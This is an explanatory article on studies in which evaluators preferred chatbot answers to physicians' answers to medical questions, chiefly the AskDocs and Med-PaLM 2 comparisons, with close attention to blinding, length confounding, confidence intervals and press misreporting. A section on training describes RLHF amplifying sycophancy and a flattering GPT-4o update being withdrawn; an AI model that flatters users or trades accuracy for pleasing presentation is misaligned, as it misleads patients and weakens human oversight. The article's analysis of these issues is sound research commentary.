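# Studies in which evaluators prefer chatbot medical answers to physicians' answers

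## What evaluators are shown and what they are asked

Since 2023, researchers have repeatedly asked people to compare a chatbot's answer to a medical question with a physician's and judge which is better. The chatbots run on large language models, which learn from large amounts of text to continue whatever a user types. Most judges did not know who or what had written each answer, and in the best-known comparisons they usually chose the chatbot's. In *Comparing Physician and Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Responses to Patient Questions*, Ayers, Poliak and colleagues (2023) found that health professionals preferred ChatGPT's answers to those of volunteer physicians on the Reddit forum AskDocs in 78.6% of evaluations. In *Toward expert-level medical question answering with large language models*, Singhal, Tu and colleagues (2025) tested Med-PaLM 2, a medical model that Google announced in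 March 2023, and found that physicians preferred its answers to those of other physicians on eight of nine criteria.

An invented example gives an idea of the task. A woman writes that her left eyelid has twitched on and off for two weeks. It doesn't hurt, she can see normally, and she wants to know if it is serious. A physician answers:

> That's very unlikely. The cause is usually tiredness, stress or too much coffee. It's worth seeing your doctor if it spreads to the rest of your face or the lid starts closing by itself.

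A chatbot answers:

> I'm sorry you're dealing with this. A twitch that won't go away can be unsettling, but eyelid twitching is common and nearly always harmless. The usual triggers are lack of sleep, stress, caffeine, alcohol, dry eyes and long hours at a screen. You could try cutting back on coffee, going to bed earlier, resting your eyes regularly and holding a warm compress on the lid for a few minutes. In rare cases, a persistent twitch can be a sign of a neurological condition. It would be best to see a doctor if it lasts more than a few weeks, if the lid closes completely or droops, if other parts of your face begin to twitch, or if the eye becomes red or swollen. I hope it settles soon.

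An evaluator, or rater, is anyone who judges answers in such a study. The evaluator sees the two texts under neutral labels such as "Response 1" and "Response 2". Both offer the same reassurance and advise seeing a doctor if the twitch spreads across the face. The longer one adds things to try, more warning signs and some sympathy. It also mentions neurological disease, which may frighten someone who is merely short of sleep. The evaluator has to decide whether these additions make the answer better or just longer, usually with little guidance on how to weigh one feature against another.

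### Choices behind every comparison

Ayers and colleagues could not use patients' private messages because ChatGPT did not then comply with American privacy rules for health records, so they took their questions from public posts. Singhal and colleagues sampled 1,066 consumer health questions from existing datasets. *A No-Code, Guideline-Based Custom GPT Outperforms Cardiologists in Response Quality* (Fujiki, Kodera and colleagues, 2026) used questions written by doctors about cardiac amyloidosis, a disease in which abnormal protein builds up in the heart. Ten non-specialist physicians wrote 106 questions, and the study kept 71 after removing duplicates. *AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals* (Howcroft, Bennett-Weston and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 15 studies of empathy, all of which used real patients' questions. Seven took them from private emails or message logs and six from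 public forums.

The physicians' answers, and the conditions in which they wrote them, vary a great deal. Forum volunteers answer strangers for free and without seeing their medical records. Physicians who write for a study follow its instructions. Those who wrote for Singhal and colleagues had no time limit, could look things up and knew they were writing for a layperson of average reading ability, but they had no particular patient or clinic in mind. The five cardiologists who wrote for Fujiki and colleagues could consult guidelines and the literature but not generative AI.

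Other researchers use correspondence from ordinary practice. In *Human vs. artificial intelligence* (2025), Krichevsky, Engeli and colleagues used 70 queries sent to the drug information service of a German university hospital, where physicians and pharmacists draft each reply and a senior physician approves it. Real messages between patients and their own doctors are rarer. Clinicians replied to their own patients with the records at hand in only two of the 15 studies that Howcroft and colleagues reviewed, and in some of the studies the human replies came from reception nurses or patient relations officers. Most of the 35 studies of AI-drafted replies to patients covered by *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* (2026) used simulated or de-identified messages.

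When evaluators prefer a chatbot's answers, they prefer them to answers that physicians wrote in one of these situations. A volunteer's quick reply is presumably easier to improve on than a text that a senior specialist has checked. Consistent with this, all three evaluators in Krichevsky and colleagues' study preferred the physicians' answers. That study is only loosely comparable with AskDocs, however, because its drug queries were also a different kind of question.

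The model and the prompt matter too. Ayers and colleagues pasted the full text of each question into a fresh session of GPT-3.5 in December 2022. Fujiki and colleagues published in July 2026, but their chatbot ran on the November 2023 version of GPT-4. They gave it a Japanese guideline on the disease as a reference and told it to act as a specialist cardiologist. Many papers leave such details out. The CHART Collaborative (2025), in *Reporting Guideline for Chatbot Health Advice Studies*, counted at least 137 studies of chatbot health advice within a year of ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Fewer than 40% reported basic details such as the date of the queries or the number of chat sessions. Authors who follow the group's checklist now state the model version, the prompts, who evaluated the answers and whether they knew the source.

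Evaluators may be physicians, other health professionals, patients or laypeople. In the AskDocs study, they were also coauthors of the paper. The choice of evaluators can change the result. *Ability of ChatGPT to Replace Doctors in Patient Education* (2025) compared answers about inflammatory bowel disease. Physicians rated the doctors' answers as more accurate, while patients rated ChatGPT's as slightly more accurate. Patients favoured the doctors on empathy, and physicians saw no difference. *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication* (2026) describes a study in which 64 patients rated answers to 100 real questions. The person who had asked the question did not judge the answer in that study or any other that Howcroft and colleagues reviewed.

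Blinding means hiding from evaluators who or what wrote each answer. Researchers shuffle the order, use neutral labels and delete sentences in which the chatbot identifies itself as an AI. Fujiki and colleagues did not even tell their evaluators that either answer came from a machine. Researchers take this care because what evaluators are told about an answer's author can change their ratings. Participants in *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) "Empathy"?* (2025) found more empathy in answers they believed a physician had written, regardless of who or what had written them.

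Blinding can fail if evaluators recognize the chatbot's answers. Krichevsky and colleagues checked how often their evaluators could do this. In *Doctor AI?* (2024), a small pilot, a rater identified the chatbot's answers on four questions out of five, helped by unclinical wording and superfluous detail. It is unclear how much this matters when the evaluators are physicians. *Real World Human-LLM Interactions* (2026) reports the same median satisfaction with model answers, 4 out of 5, in blinded and unblinded rounds. But in the unblinded round the physicians had also prompted the models themselves, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of blinding.

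In a pairwise preference, the evaluator chooses between two answers. Ayers and colleagues and Fujiki and colleagues forced a choice, while Singhal and colleagues allowed ties. Evaluators can instead score each answer alone, often on a five-point scale from very poor to very good. Reading answers side by side makes small differences easier to see, but a slight preference then counts as much as a strong one. Singhal and colleagues found no clear difference between Med-PaLM 2 and physicians when raters scored answers to 140 questions one at a time, but a clear difference when raters chose between pairs of answers to a larger set of 1,066. The larger sample probably explains some of that contrast.

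Singhal and colleagues had evaluators judge answers on nine dimensions, or axes, including agreement with medical consensus, likelihood of harm, omission of important information, and inclusion of wrong or irrelevant content. On the eyelid question, the last two axes could easily favor different answers, because the physician might leave out more and the chatbot might include more that the woman asking didn't need. When evaluators are asked only which response is better, each weighs these differences privately.

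### Reading a preference rate

The preference rate is the share of pairwise choices that go to one source. If an imaginary study had 100 questions and three evaluators for each, it would produce 300 choices, and if 210 went to the chatbot, its preference rate would be 70%. A different sample would have given a slightly different figure, so researchers add a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that would capture the true rate in 95% of repeated studies. If the 300 choices were independent, the interval would run from about 65% to 75%.

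They are not independent. Suppose the physician dashed off a careless reply to question 17. All three evaluators will probably choose the chatbot, and the researchers have then learned about one careless reply three times over. The usual measure of this overlap is the intra-cluster correlation, ρ. It is 0 when ratings of the same question are no more alike than ratings of different questions, and 1 when they are identical. *Intra-cluster correlation coefficients in primary care patients* (2020) gives the standard correction for clinical trials, the design effect:

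design effect = 1 + (n − 1)ρ

Here n is the number of ratings per question. Dividing the total number of ratings by the design effect gives the equivalent number of independent ratings. With three ratings per question and ρ at 0.5, the design effect is 2, so the 300 choices are equivalent to 150 independent ones and the interval widens to roughly 63% to 77%. With ρ at 1, they are equivalent to only 100, one per question, and the interval widens to 61% to 79%. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) makes the same point about tests of language models, where analysts who ignore such clusters report intervals that are too narrow.

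Choices also cluster by evaluator. Fujiki and colleagues treated 710 choices, made by ten non-specialists on 71 questions, as if they were independent, and reported a preference rate of 81.1% with an interval of 78.1% to 83.8%. Yet one of the ten chose the chatbot only 31.0% of the time and another 97.2%, so ten other physicians could easily have produced a figure outside that interval. A proper correction would probably still show a majority for the chatbot, but with much more uncertainty. Singhal and colleagues did allow for clustering by answer, keeping multiple ratings of the same answer together when they calculated the interval.

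Inter-rater agreement is how closely different evaluators' judgments of the same answer match. The raw percentage overstates it, because evaluators also agree by chance. If two evaluators each pick the chatbot at random 80% of the time, they will agree on 68% of questions (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). If they actually agree on 84%, that is halfway between 68% and 100%, so a coefficient that corrects for chance in this way is 0.5. Krichevsky and colleagues used such a coefficient, Krippendorff's alpha, and counted 0.8 or more as reliable and anything under 0.667 as insufficient.

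The agreement score depends on the coefficient used. Singhal and colleagues used Randolph's kappa for the answers that raters scored singly. With two options, it assumes 50% agreement by chance, however lopsided the choices are, so the same two evaluators would score 0.68. Singhal and colleagues did not measure agreement on the pairwise choices. Only three of the 15 studies in Howcroft and colleagues' review reported any test of reliability. High agreement also doesn't show that evaluators are accurate, since those who all prefer long answers will tend to agree.

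### Two readings of the same preference

Evaluators may often prefer chatbot answers because they recognise better medical content, such as accurate facts, sound reasoning from the symptoms, or a warning sign that the physician left out. Or they may be responding to length, tone and warmth, and would have chosen the longer, kinder answer even if its medical content were no better. In that case, length is a confounder, a feature that differs between the two sets of answers and could explain the preference in place of medical quality. In the two best-known papers, Ayers and colleagues wrote that evaluators may have mistaken length for empathy, and Singhal and colleagues wrote that longer answers may have helped their model's ratings.

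Some features, such as completeness, fit both readings. The chatbot's advice about a drooping lid is medical content, and a physician could reasonably prefer an answer that includes it, but it also makes the answer longer and look more thorough. An evaluator who rewards completeness may be responding to the advice, to the appearance of thoroughness, or to a mixture that they couldn't separate themselves. Warmth also fits both readings. Howcroft and colleagues point to evidence that empathic care reduces patients' pain and anxiety, so sympathy can't be dismissed as decoration. But a sympathetic sentence from a chatbot may not have that effect, and a rater who isn't the patient is poorly placed to judge whether it does.

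If evaluators prefer the chatbot's answers for their content, the preference should largely remain when researchers shorten those answers or adjust statistically for length, and specialists who check the facts should find them at least as accurate as the physicians' answers. If the preference is due to presentation, it should shrink as the two sets of answers become more alike in length and tone, and evaluators could prefer the chatbot's answers even when they contain more errors.

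### Why it matters for training and oversight

Companies train chatbots partly on human choices of just this kind. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of outputs, a second model called the reward model learns to predict which one they will pick, and further training pushes the chatbot toward answers with a high predicted reward. In the widely used Bradley–Terry version, the predicted chance that people prefer answer A to answer B depends only on the gap between their rewards:

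P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(reward of A − reward of B))

A gap of one point means that A wins about 73% of the time.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) showed in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* that, when optimisation is light, a trait becomes more or less common in proportion to its covariance with the reward, measured over the answers the model would have given beforehand. If answers with the trait receive a higher average reward than answers without it, the trait becomes more common, whether or not it benefits anyone.

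Shapira and colleagues studied sycophancy, the tendency to endorse what a user believes even when it is false. They used reward models to score answers to questions in which the user had suggested something wrong. On roughly 30 to 40% of these questions, answers that agreed with the user scored higher on average than answers that corrected the user. Picking the highest-scoring answer out of many then made agreement more frequent on those questions and less frequent on the others, so optimisation also increases truthfulness where truthful answers score higher. The study did not test sympathy or length in medical answers, though the same theorem would apply. Sycophancy has also appeared in a deployed product, GPT-4o. OpenAI withdrew an update to the model in April 2025 after it became excessively flattering, as *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) recounts.

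This kind of training in effect prepares a chatbot for the preference study, while a physician answering questions on a forum has had no such preparation. That helps patients if evaluators reward good medicine. But if evaluators can't tell good medicine from a pleasing answer, their choices will reinforce whatever pleased them, and they will be poor supervisors of the next model. Singhal and colleagues concluded that as models approach physicians' level, measuring progress will require highly specialised evaluators and work on scalable oversight, the study of how people can supervise systems whose output they cannot easily check.

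## ChatGPT against volunteer physicians on Reddit's AskDocs

Ayers and colleagues published their comparison in *JAMA Internal Medicine* on April 28, 2023, five months after ChatGPT's release. Their source was r/AskDocs, a forum with about 474,000 members where anyone could post a medical question or reply to one. Moderators verified the credentials of health professionals who volunteered answers, and the forum displayed those credentials next to their replies.

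The researchers drew 195 exchanges at random from October 2022, each with one member's question and one physician's answer. ChatGPT came out at the end of November, so none of these physicians could have used it. The researchers left out replies from other professionals and laypeople because they expected physicians' answers to be better. Thirteen questions had a second physician reply, but including these replies made almost no difference to the results. The researchers collected GPT-3.5's answers on December 22 and 23.

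Four physicians and a nurse practitioner, all among the paper's eleven authors, judged the answers. Three of the five reviewed each exchange, for a total of 585 evaluations. Each evaluator read the question and both answers, picked the better answer, and scored both from 1 to 5 for the quality of their information and for their empathy or bedside manner. On the quality scale, 3 meant "acceptable" and 4 meant "good". On the empathy scale, 3 meant "moderately empathetic" and 4 meant "empathetic". The researchers averaged the three evaluators' scores for each answer.

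| Result | ChatGPT | Physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the 585 choices | 78.6% | 21.4% |
| Mean quality score | 4.13 | 3.26 |
| Answers below "acceptable" quality | 2.6% | 27.2% |
| Answers of "good" quality or better | 78.5% | 22.1% |
| Mean empathy score | 3.65 | 2.15 |
| Answers rated "empathetic" or better | 45.1% | 4.6% |
| Mean length in words | 211 | 52 |

Evaluators rated 53 physician answers below "acceptable", compared with five of ChatGPT's. This gap may matter more than the preference rate, because a bad answer can harm a patient more than an adequate one. The scores don't show whether those 53 answers were wrong or just too short to be useful.

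News reports gave more attention to the empathy result, because ChatGPT's answers were 9.8 times as likely to be rated at least "empathetic". That ratio compares 88 answers with nine, and it is so large mainly because very few of the physicians' answers were rated that highly. The average scores differed by 1.5 points, and more than half of ChatGPT's answers were also rated below "empathetic".

### The printed examples

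Ayers and colleagues printed six of the exchanges with their scores. Evaluators picked ChatGPT in 15 of the 18 choices they made on these exchanges, or 83%, close to the overall rate.

One person had splashed bleach in an eye and was afraid of going blind. The physician wrote that it sounded as if the person would be fine, advised flushing the eye, and gave the number for Poison Control. ChatGPT left out Poison Control but explained how to rinse the eye (hold it open under a gentle stream of water for at least 15 minutes) and which symptoms called for urgent care. All three evaluators preferred ChatGPT's answer, and they had a good medical reason, since someone with bleach in their eye needs to know how long to rinse.

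The evaluators' judgment looks weaker on the toothpick question. Someone had swallowed a toothpick and asked about the risk of dying. The physician replied that after a few hours it had probably reached the intestines, where it would be hard to retrieve, and that stomach pain would be a reason to go to an emergency room. ChatGPT answered that a person without symptoms could safely assume the toothpick had passed through the digestive system. All three evaluators preferred ChatGPT's answer and rated its quality 4.67 on average, against 3.33 for the physician's. James Davenport, a professor of information technology at the University of Bath, considered the physician's answer more accurate. His comment appeared in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study comparing physician and AI chatbot responses*, a collection of scientists' comments for journalists. Davenport has a point, because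 a lack of symptoms doesn't show that a toothpick has left the body. But ChatGPT's answer also listed more warning signs, and the physician's remark that many people swallow razor blades without trouble may not have been reassuring.

In the head injury example, a runner had hit a metal bar and had a lump, a headache and a sore neck. The physician listed eight warning signs and told the runner to rush to the emergency room if any appeared in the next 24 hours. ChatGPT gave a similar list and also recommended a medical evaluation, described concussion, explained that symptoms can take days to appear and advised rest. The physician's answer scored higher on quality, 4.67 to 4.33, but all three evaluators preferred ChatGPT's.

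The physician's three quality scores total only one point more than ChatGPT's (14 against 13, or averages of 4.67 and 4.33). Still, for the physician's total to be higher, at least one evaluator must have given the physician the higher quality score and yet preferred ChatGPT's answer overall. Empathy is an obvious explanation, since ChatGPT's answer scored 4.67 for it and the physician's 2.33. The evaluator may also have liked the direct recommendation to see someone, which was what the runner had asked about.

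The question about a lingering cough appears to be the reverse case. The physician suggested a decongestant, warned that it could cause rebound congestion, and said that a cough like this mostly takes time. The physician added that if the cough was worse at night, it could be mild asthma, and an inhaler might be worth trying. ChatGPT gave general advice: fluids, a humidifier, cough medicine, handwashing, and a visit to a health care provider if the cough persisted. ChatGPT's answer scored slightly higher than the physician's on quality (4.00 against 3.67) and empathy (3.00 against 2.67), but only one in three evaluators preferred it.

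This result can occur without any evaluator contradicting their own scores. Suppose the evaluator who chose ChatGPT scored its answer 5 for quality and the physician's 3, the second evaluator scored both answers 4, and the third scored ChatGPT's answer 3 and the physician's 4. ChatGPT would have the higher average, 4.00 against 3.67, although only one evaluator scored its answer higher.

Physicians won a vote in only one other printed example, in which someone had noticed a little blood after a bowel movement, a painful swelling and a bad smell. The physician thought it could be an infected pilonidal cyst, a pocket that forms near the tailbone. ChatGPT's answer listed hemorrhoids, fissures, infection, abscesses, cancer and inflammatory bowel disease, but not a pilonidal cyst. Physicians had committed to a particular diagnosis in both examples where they won votes, and in none of the other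 four. This may be a coincidence, but it would make sense for clinicians to value a colleague's specific guess over a list.

Evaluators could have meant different things by "better". Maria Liakata, who studies language processing at Queen Mary University of London, told the Science Media Centre that the question was rather vague, and that researchers in the field usually ask about separate aspects of a text as well as for an overall score. Ayers and colleagues did ask separately about quality and empathy, and acknowledged that each has parts, such as accuracy and responsiveness, that future studies could separate.

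### The link between quality and empathy

Ayers and colleagues also reported the correlation between quality and empathy scores, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one. It was 0.59 for physicians' answers and 0.32 for ChatGPT's. Answers that scored well for empathy tended to score well for quality too, but this tendency was weaker among ChatGPT's answers.

Warmth may have made the information seem better. But physicians who put more effort into a reply probably write more useful information and kinder sentences, which would produce the same correlation without any bias. The procedure could also have contributed. The same people gave both scores just after choosing the better answer, so they may have given that answer higher scores on both scales because they had picked it. Some evaluators may also have been more generous than others on both scales.

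The correlation for ChatGPT could be lower partly because its quality scores varied less, which tends to weaken correlations. Their standard deviation was about 0.53, against 0.78 for the physicians' scores (both calculated from the published confidence intervals). The lower correlation therefore doesn't necessarily mean that evaluators separated tone from content more carefully when they read ChatGPT's answers.

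The two correlations also cannot explain why evaluators preferred ChatGPT, because each describes differences among answers from one source, not differences between ChatGPT and the physicians. To find out how much empathy contributed, researchers would have to change an answer's tone while keeping its medical content the same.

### Were the physicians' answers a fair baseline?

A quarter of the physicians' replies were 17 words or fewer, and nobody had told these volunteers that their replies would be compared with ChatGPT's. Although PsyPost titled its article *ChatGPT gives better answers to health-related questions than human physicians*, it asked how much effort the physicians had made and said the results would probably differ if they had tried their hardest.

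Vannacci, Bonaiuti and Ravaldi (2023) made a related criticism about tone in a letter to the journal, *Machine-Made Empathy?*. They noted that the physicians wrote in the usual style of a social network, while ChatGPT used its standard conversational manner. They suggested that telling ChatGPT to write like a Reddit user might have made their answers more comparable. Davenport also pointed out that the physicians knew their answers were public, while ChatGPT is designed for a conversation with one person. The journal also printed a letter by Cadiente, Chen and Pilkington (2023) and a reply by Ayers, Dredze and Smith (2023).

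In the paper, Ayers and colleagues called the use of forum exchanges the study's main limitation. They noted that physicians in practice may draw on an established relationship with the patient, and that patients also write about test results, refills and appointments. According to the press release from the university's Qualcomm Institute, *Study finds ChatGPT outperforms physicians in providing high-quality, empathetic advice*, members of the team had found the exchanges similar to those in their own clinical work. That experience is relevant, but the researchers did not compare the forum replies with a sample of clinic messages.

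Nello Cristianini, a professor of artificial intelligence at the University of Bath, told the Science Media Centre that the comparison was fair in one respect, because the physician and ChatGPT had the same question and no other information about the patient. He added that answering text with text is natural for a language model but not for a doctor, who can normally examine the patient and ask what happened next.

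Physicians' replies on Reddit were a weak baseline in a newer sample as well as the 2022 one. *Development and Pilot Evaluation of a Standardized and Accessible Rubric (OMNI)* compares Reddit replies labelled as physicians' with answers from GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. On nine of ten criteria, at least 45% of the ratings of the physician-labelled replies were negative. Gemini's answers received more than 90% positive ratings on nine criteria, and GPT-5's did on seven. The models have improved a great deal since GPT-3.5, but forum replies are still easy to beat.

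### What the evaluators could judge

The evaluators did not score accuracy separately or check specifically for invented information. Ayers and colleagues listed this as a limitation, but added that evaluators considered accuracy when they scored quality and made their overall choice. In Harvard Health's *Can AI answer medical questions better than your doctor?*, the physician Robert Shmerling wrote that evaluators had not assessed actual accuracy. That is a little too strong, since a clinician who noticed a dangerous error would presumably have lowered the quality score. But nobody compared the answers with a reference, and the toothpick example suggests that three professionals could miss a confident overstatement.

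Shmerling also objected that the criteria were untested, and the researchers had written that they neither piloted nor validated their scales. They justified averaging the scores by saying that people do the same where no objectively correct answer exists, as in judging figure skating or grant applications. But some medical questions do have correct answers, such as whether a toothpick has left someone's body. Averaging also reduces only the effect of one judge's quirks, not that of a preference the judges share, such as a liking for thorough answers.

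The blinding is also doubtful. Ayers and colleagues removed phrases that identified the chatbot, but its answers were still about four times as long as the physicians'. Davenport thought that length and style must have made the source obvious, and Shmerling thought so for at least some answers. The paper reports no test of whether evaluators could guess the source. Krichevsky and colleagues tested this in a later study of drug queries, and their three evaluators recognised between 98.6% and 100% of the chatbot's answers, even though the gap in length was smaller, with medians of 186 and 77 words. Evaluators in early 2023 had seen much less chatbot prose, so they may have done worse, but it is hard to believe that they often couldn't tell which answers were the chatbot's.

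This matters more because the evaluators were also authors and knew that each pair contained one answer from ChatGPT. The researchers acknowledged that this could have biased the assessments. They don't seem to have expected such a large win, though, since they chose their sample size to detect a 55% to 45% split and Ayers told reporters that the team had not expected the result. *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) "Empathy"?*, a later experiment with online participants, also found higher ratings for the chatbot's answers, so the authors' involvement is unlikely to explain the whole preference.

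The length of the answers is the most obvious confounder. Mirella Lapata, a professor of natural language processing at Edinburgh, told the Science Media Centre that without controlling for length, no one could know whether the evaluators had judged style or content. Ayers and colleagues partially checked for this and found that ChatGPT's lead was smaller, but still present, against the longer physician replies.

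### The confidence interval

Ayers and colleagues gave the 78.6% preference rate a 95% confidence interval of 75.0% to 81.8%. A common formula, the Wilson interval with a continuity correction, produces exactly these limits for 460 choices out of 585. The formula assumes that every choice is independent, but these choices were not, because three evaluators judged each exchange.

If the three evaluators had always agreed, the study would have contained only 195 independent choices, and the same formula would give an interval of about 72% to 84%. With partial agreement, the interval would lie between those two. The evaluators' average scores put 78.5% of ChatGPT's answers at good quality or better. That share is almost identical to the preference rate, but its interval is wider, at 72.3% to 84.1%, because averaging the scores first left the researchers with 195 answers to count instead of 585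 ratings.

Even the wider interval leaves a clear majority for ChatGPT. The small number of evaluators is a bigger problem, and neither calculation accounts for it. If the five split the work evenly, each made 117 choices, and one evaluator who chose ChatGPT every time instead of half the time would raise the overall rate by ten percentage points. The researchers reported neither a rate for each evaluator nor a coefficient of inter-rater agreement. Given how widely the ten physicians in Fujiki and colleagues' study differed, another panel of five might well have produced a figure outside 72% to 84%.

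### From drafting aid to "better than doctors"

Ayers and colleagues proposed that chatbots might draft replies to patients' messages for clinicians to edit. They had not tested this, and they called for randomized trials of whether it improved the replies, reduced burnout or helped patients. They wrote that more research was necessary before anyone could draw definitive conclusions about clinical use.

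According to Advisory Board's *What ChatGPT does better than doctors, according to one study* (2023), UC San Diego Health, UW Health and Stanford Health Care had begun or were planning pilots in which ChatGPT drafted replies from the patient's message and a shortened medical history. These early systems handled matters such as prescription requests and paperwork, but not requests for medical advice, which the study had tested. A physician at UC San Diego said the first drafts needed heavy editing but saved time looking things up in the chart.

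Two commentaries accompanied the paper. In *Medicine in the Era of Artificial Intelligence*, Brender (2023), a hospital trainee who had spent nights filling in notes, hoped that chatbots would take over letters, forms and discharge instructions. Medical scribes had disappointed, with mixed effects on quality and burnout, and Brender warned that chatbots might too. The other commentary, by Jonathan Chen of Stanford and coauthors, urged caution because the technology could worsen existing biases or cause other harm. Chen told Stanford Medicine that no trainee should be using these models as a medical reference yet, and that researchers needed to evaluate how using them affected patients and clinicians, rather than the systems themselves.

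The publicity made bolder claims. The Qualcomm Institute put "outperforms physicians" in the title of its press release, which quoted Jessica Kelley, the nurse practitioner among the evaluators, praising ChatGPT's "nuanced and accurate information". HealthDay's *Artificial intelligence is coming to a medical practice near you* (2023) presented this praise as a finding, saying the professionals had found nearly 80% of ChatGPT's answers "more nuanced, accurate and detailed" than the physicians'. The evaluators had preferred ChatGPT in nearly 80% of evaluations, but they had not judged accuracy separately. Ayers told HealthDay that AI had "won in a landslide", though he also said that it would not replace physicians and that it would be risky to simply switch the product on and market it.

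HealthExec's *AI outplays physicians at informing patients and feeling their pain too* misreported the same percentage as ChatGPT giving superior medical advice almost 80% of the time. The headline of ScienceAlert's *ChatGPT scored higher on a medical quiz than a real human doctor* described a quiz that never took place, though the article itself was more careful. Advisory Board reported the scores for the bleach question as averages for the whole study, so it gave ChatGPT's average empathy score as 4.67 instead of 3.65.

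Other accounts misdescribed the evaluators. Relias Media's *Artificial Intelligence Might Help Clinicians Answer Patient Questions*, a newsletter article for clinicians, described the coauthors as an independent review panel. Newser's *In ChatGPT vs. Actual Doctors, an 'Unexpected' Result* (2023) said in a subheading that patients had rated the answers. Lantos, a physician, described patients reading the responses in a later essay, *Empathy in the Age of AI*. No patients rated the answers in the study, and Ayers and colleagues had warned that patients might judge empathy differently.

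## Med-PaLM 2 against answers physicians wrote for the study

Google's researchers compared Med-PaLM 2 with physicians who, unlike the volunteers on AskDocs, were writing for a study, had as much time as they wanted and could look things up. Singhal, Tu and colleagues described the evaluation in a May 2023 preprint, *Towards Expert-Level Medical Question Answering with Large Language Models*. Their January 2025 version in *Nature Medicine* added a small pilot with questions from hospital specialists.

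### The questions and the physicians' answers

Most of the 1,066 questions came from HealthSearchQA, which Singhal, Azizi and colleagues (2023) compiled for *Large language models encode clinical knowledge*, their paper on the first Med-PaLM. They entered conditions and symptoms into a search engine and collected the questions it suggested, such as "How serious is atrial fibrillation?" and "Is blood in phlegm serious?". The rest came from two older sets, one of queries people had sent to the US National Library of Medicine and one of common questions about medicines.

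These questions include no details about the person asking. The runner on AskDocs described the accident and the symptoms, but someone who types "Is blood in phlegm serious?" might be a teenager with a nosebleed or a lifelong smoker. A doctor would want to know which, and neither Med-PaLM 2 nor the physicians could ask. Singhal and colleagues acknowledged that asking for more information may be a better response to some questions than listing every possible cause.

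The physicians had unlimited time but wrote short answers, one per question. Their answers to a subset of 140 questions averaged 343 characters, or about 57 words at six characters per word, only slightly longer than the 52-word average on AskDocs. They may have thought lay readers wanted short answers. The researchers had not shown them examples of answers that raters would consider good or bad, and acknowledged in the preprint that this might have affected the results.

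Google built Med-PaLM 2 by further training PaLM 2, a general language model, mostly on multiple-choice questions from medical exams. The training data also included 64 examples from the same three collections of consumer questions, weighted to make up a quarter of the mixture. The physicians might have written differently if they had read those examples too.

Fifteen physicians rated the answers. Six were in the United States, five in India and four in Britain, and their fields ranged from general practice to surgery. Three had written answers for the earlier Med-PaLM study. These three did not rate their own answers, and at least eight weeks passed between writing and rating.

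### Nine judgments about each pair

Raters compared each pair of answers on nine axes and could call a tie on any of them. On four axes, they chose the answer that better reflected the consensus of scientists and clinicians, showed a better understanding of the question, recalled relevant or correct facts better, or reasoned better. On the other five, they chose the answer that had more content it shouldn't contain, had more important omissions, showed more demographic bias, could cause more severe harm, or was more likely to cause harm. The table gives the results from the preprint. Because raters picked the worse answer on the last five axes, the table counts a vote for the physician's answer on those axes as favouring Med-PaLM 2.

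| Axis | Favoured Med-PaLM 2 | Favoured the physician | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical consensus | 72.9% | 11.8% | 15.3% |
| Reading comprehension | 56.9% | 9.6% | 33.5% |
| Knowledge recall | 80.1% | 8.8% | 11.2% |
| Reasoning | 73.0% | 8.4% | 18.6% |
| Inaccurate or irrelevant content | 14.1% | 26.6% | 59.4% |
| Omission of important information | 64.0% | 6.3% | 29.7% |
| Demographic bias | 4.3% | 1.3% | 94.3% |
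| Extent of possible harm | 41.8% | 6.4% | 51.8% |
| Likelihood of possible harm | 44.5% | 6.7% | 48.8% |

Raters favoured Med-PaLM 2's answers on eight of the nine axes and the physicians' answers on the other, inaccurate or irrelevant content. They did not judge which answer was better overall, so none of these figures is directly comparable to the 78.6% from AskDocs. Ties also complicate the comparison, since excluding them would raise Med-PaLM 2's share on medical consensus from 72.9% to 86%.

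The count of eight out of nine gives small and large leads equal weight. On demographic bias, raters called 94.3% of pairs a tie, favouring Med-PaLM 2's answer in about 45 pairs and the physician's in about 14. On knowledge recall, they favoured Med-PaLM 2's answers about nine times as often as the physicians'.

Some of Med-PaLM 2's biggest leads are on axes that clearly favor longer answers, which have more room for relevant facts and are less likely to omit something important. The physicians did better on the axis where extra length is most likely to hurt, which measures whether an answer contains content it shouldn't. The published figures for that axis don't separate false statements, such as one about a drug dose, from unnecessary ones, such as one about diet.

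Raters also probably did not judge the nine axes separately. Singhal and colleagues printed a few comparisons between answers from Med-PaLM 2 and the first Med-PaLM, which raters judged on the same axes. When asked whether incontinence can be cured, the first Med-PaLM answered that medication, surgery and behavioural changes can treat it, and that a cure depends on the cause and severity. Med-PaLM 2's answer was about twice as long. It explained what incontinence is, added that many cases are chronic but manageable, mentioned bladder training and absorbent pads, and recommended seeing a doctor.

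Raters favored the longer answer on every axis except bias, where the two tied. They marked the shorter one down for omissions, inaccurate or irrelevant content, and possible harm, although it is hard to find anything harmful in it. A rater who likes one answer may judge it more favorably on every axis, which psychologists call the halo effect. If that happened often, the nine results are closer to one or two separate findings than to nine.

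The typhoid example is more convincing. The first Med-PaLM began by saying typhoid has no cure, then named antibiotics that treat it. Med-PaLM 2 called antibiotics the best treatment and told the patient to finish the course. The same pattern of judgments makes sense here because the first Med-PaLM's answer could mislead a patient.

The preprint's confidence intervals are probably too narrow because they ignore differences between raters. For the 72.9% on medical consensus, the interval is 70.2% to 75.5%. A display fault removed eight pairs, which left 1,058, apparently with one rating each. If the 15 raters split the work evenly, each judged about 71 pairs. The design effect applies here too, with n as the number of choices per rater. Even if ρ were only 0.05, the design effect would be about 4.5 and the interval would widen to roughly 67% to 79%, which would still be a clear majority for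 Med-PaLM 2.

### Separate scores for 140 questions

Physicians also rated answers to 140 of the questions one at a time, and Med-PaLM 2 had no clear lead in these ratings. Its answers got the best rating for agreement with medical consensus 91.7% of the time, compared with 92.1% for the physicians' answers. The figures were 95.5% and 97.1% for low likelihood of harm, and 88.1% and 87.1% for including all the important content.

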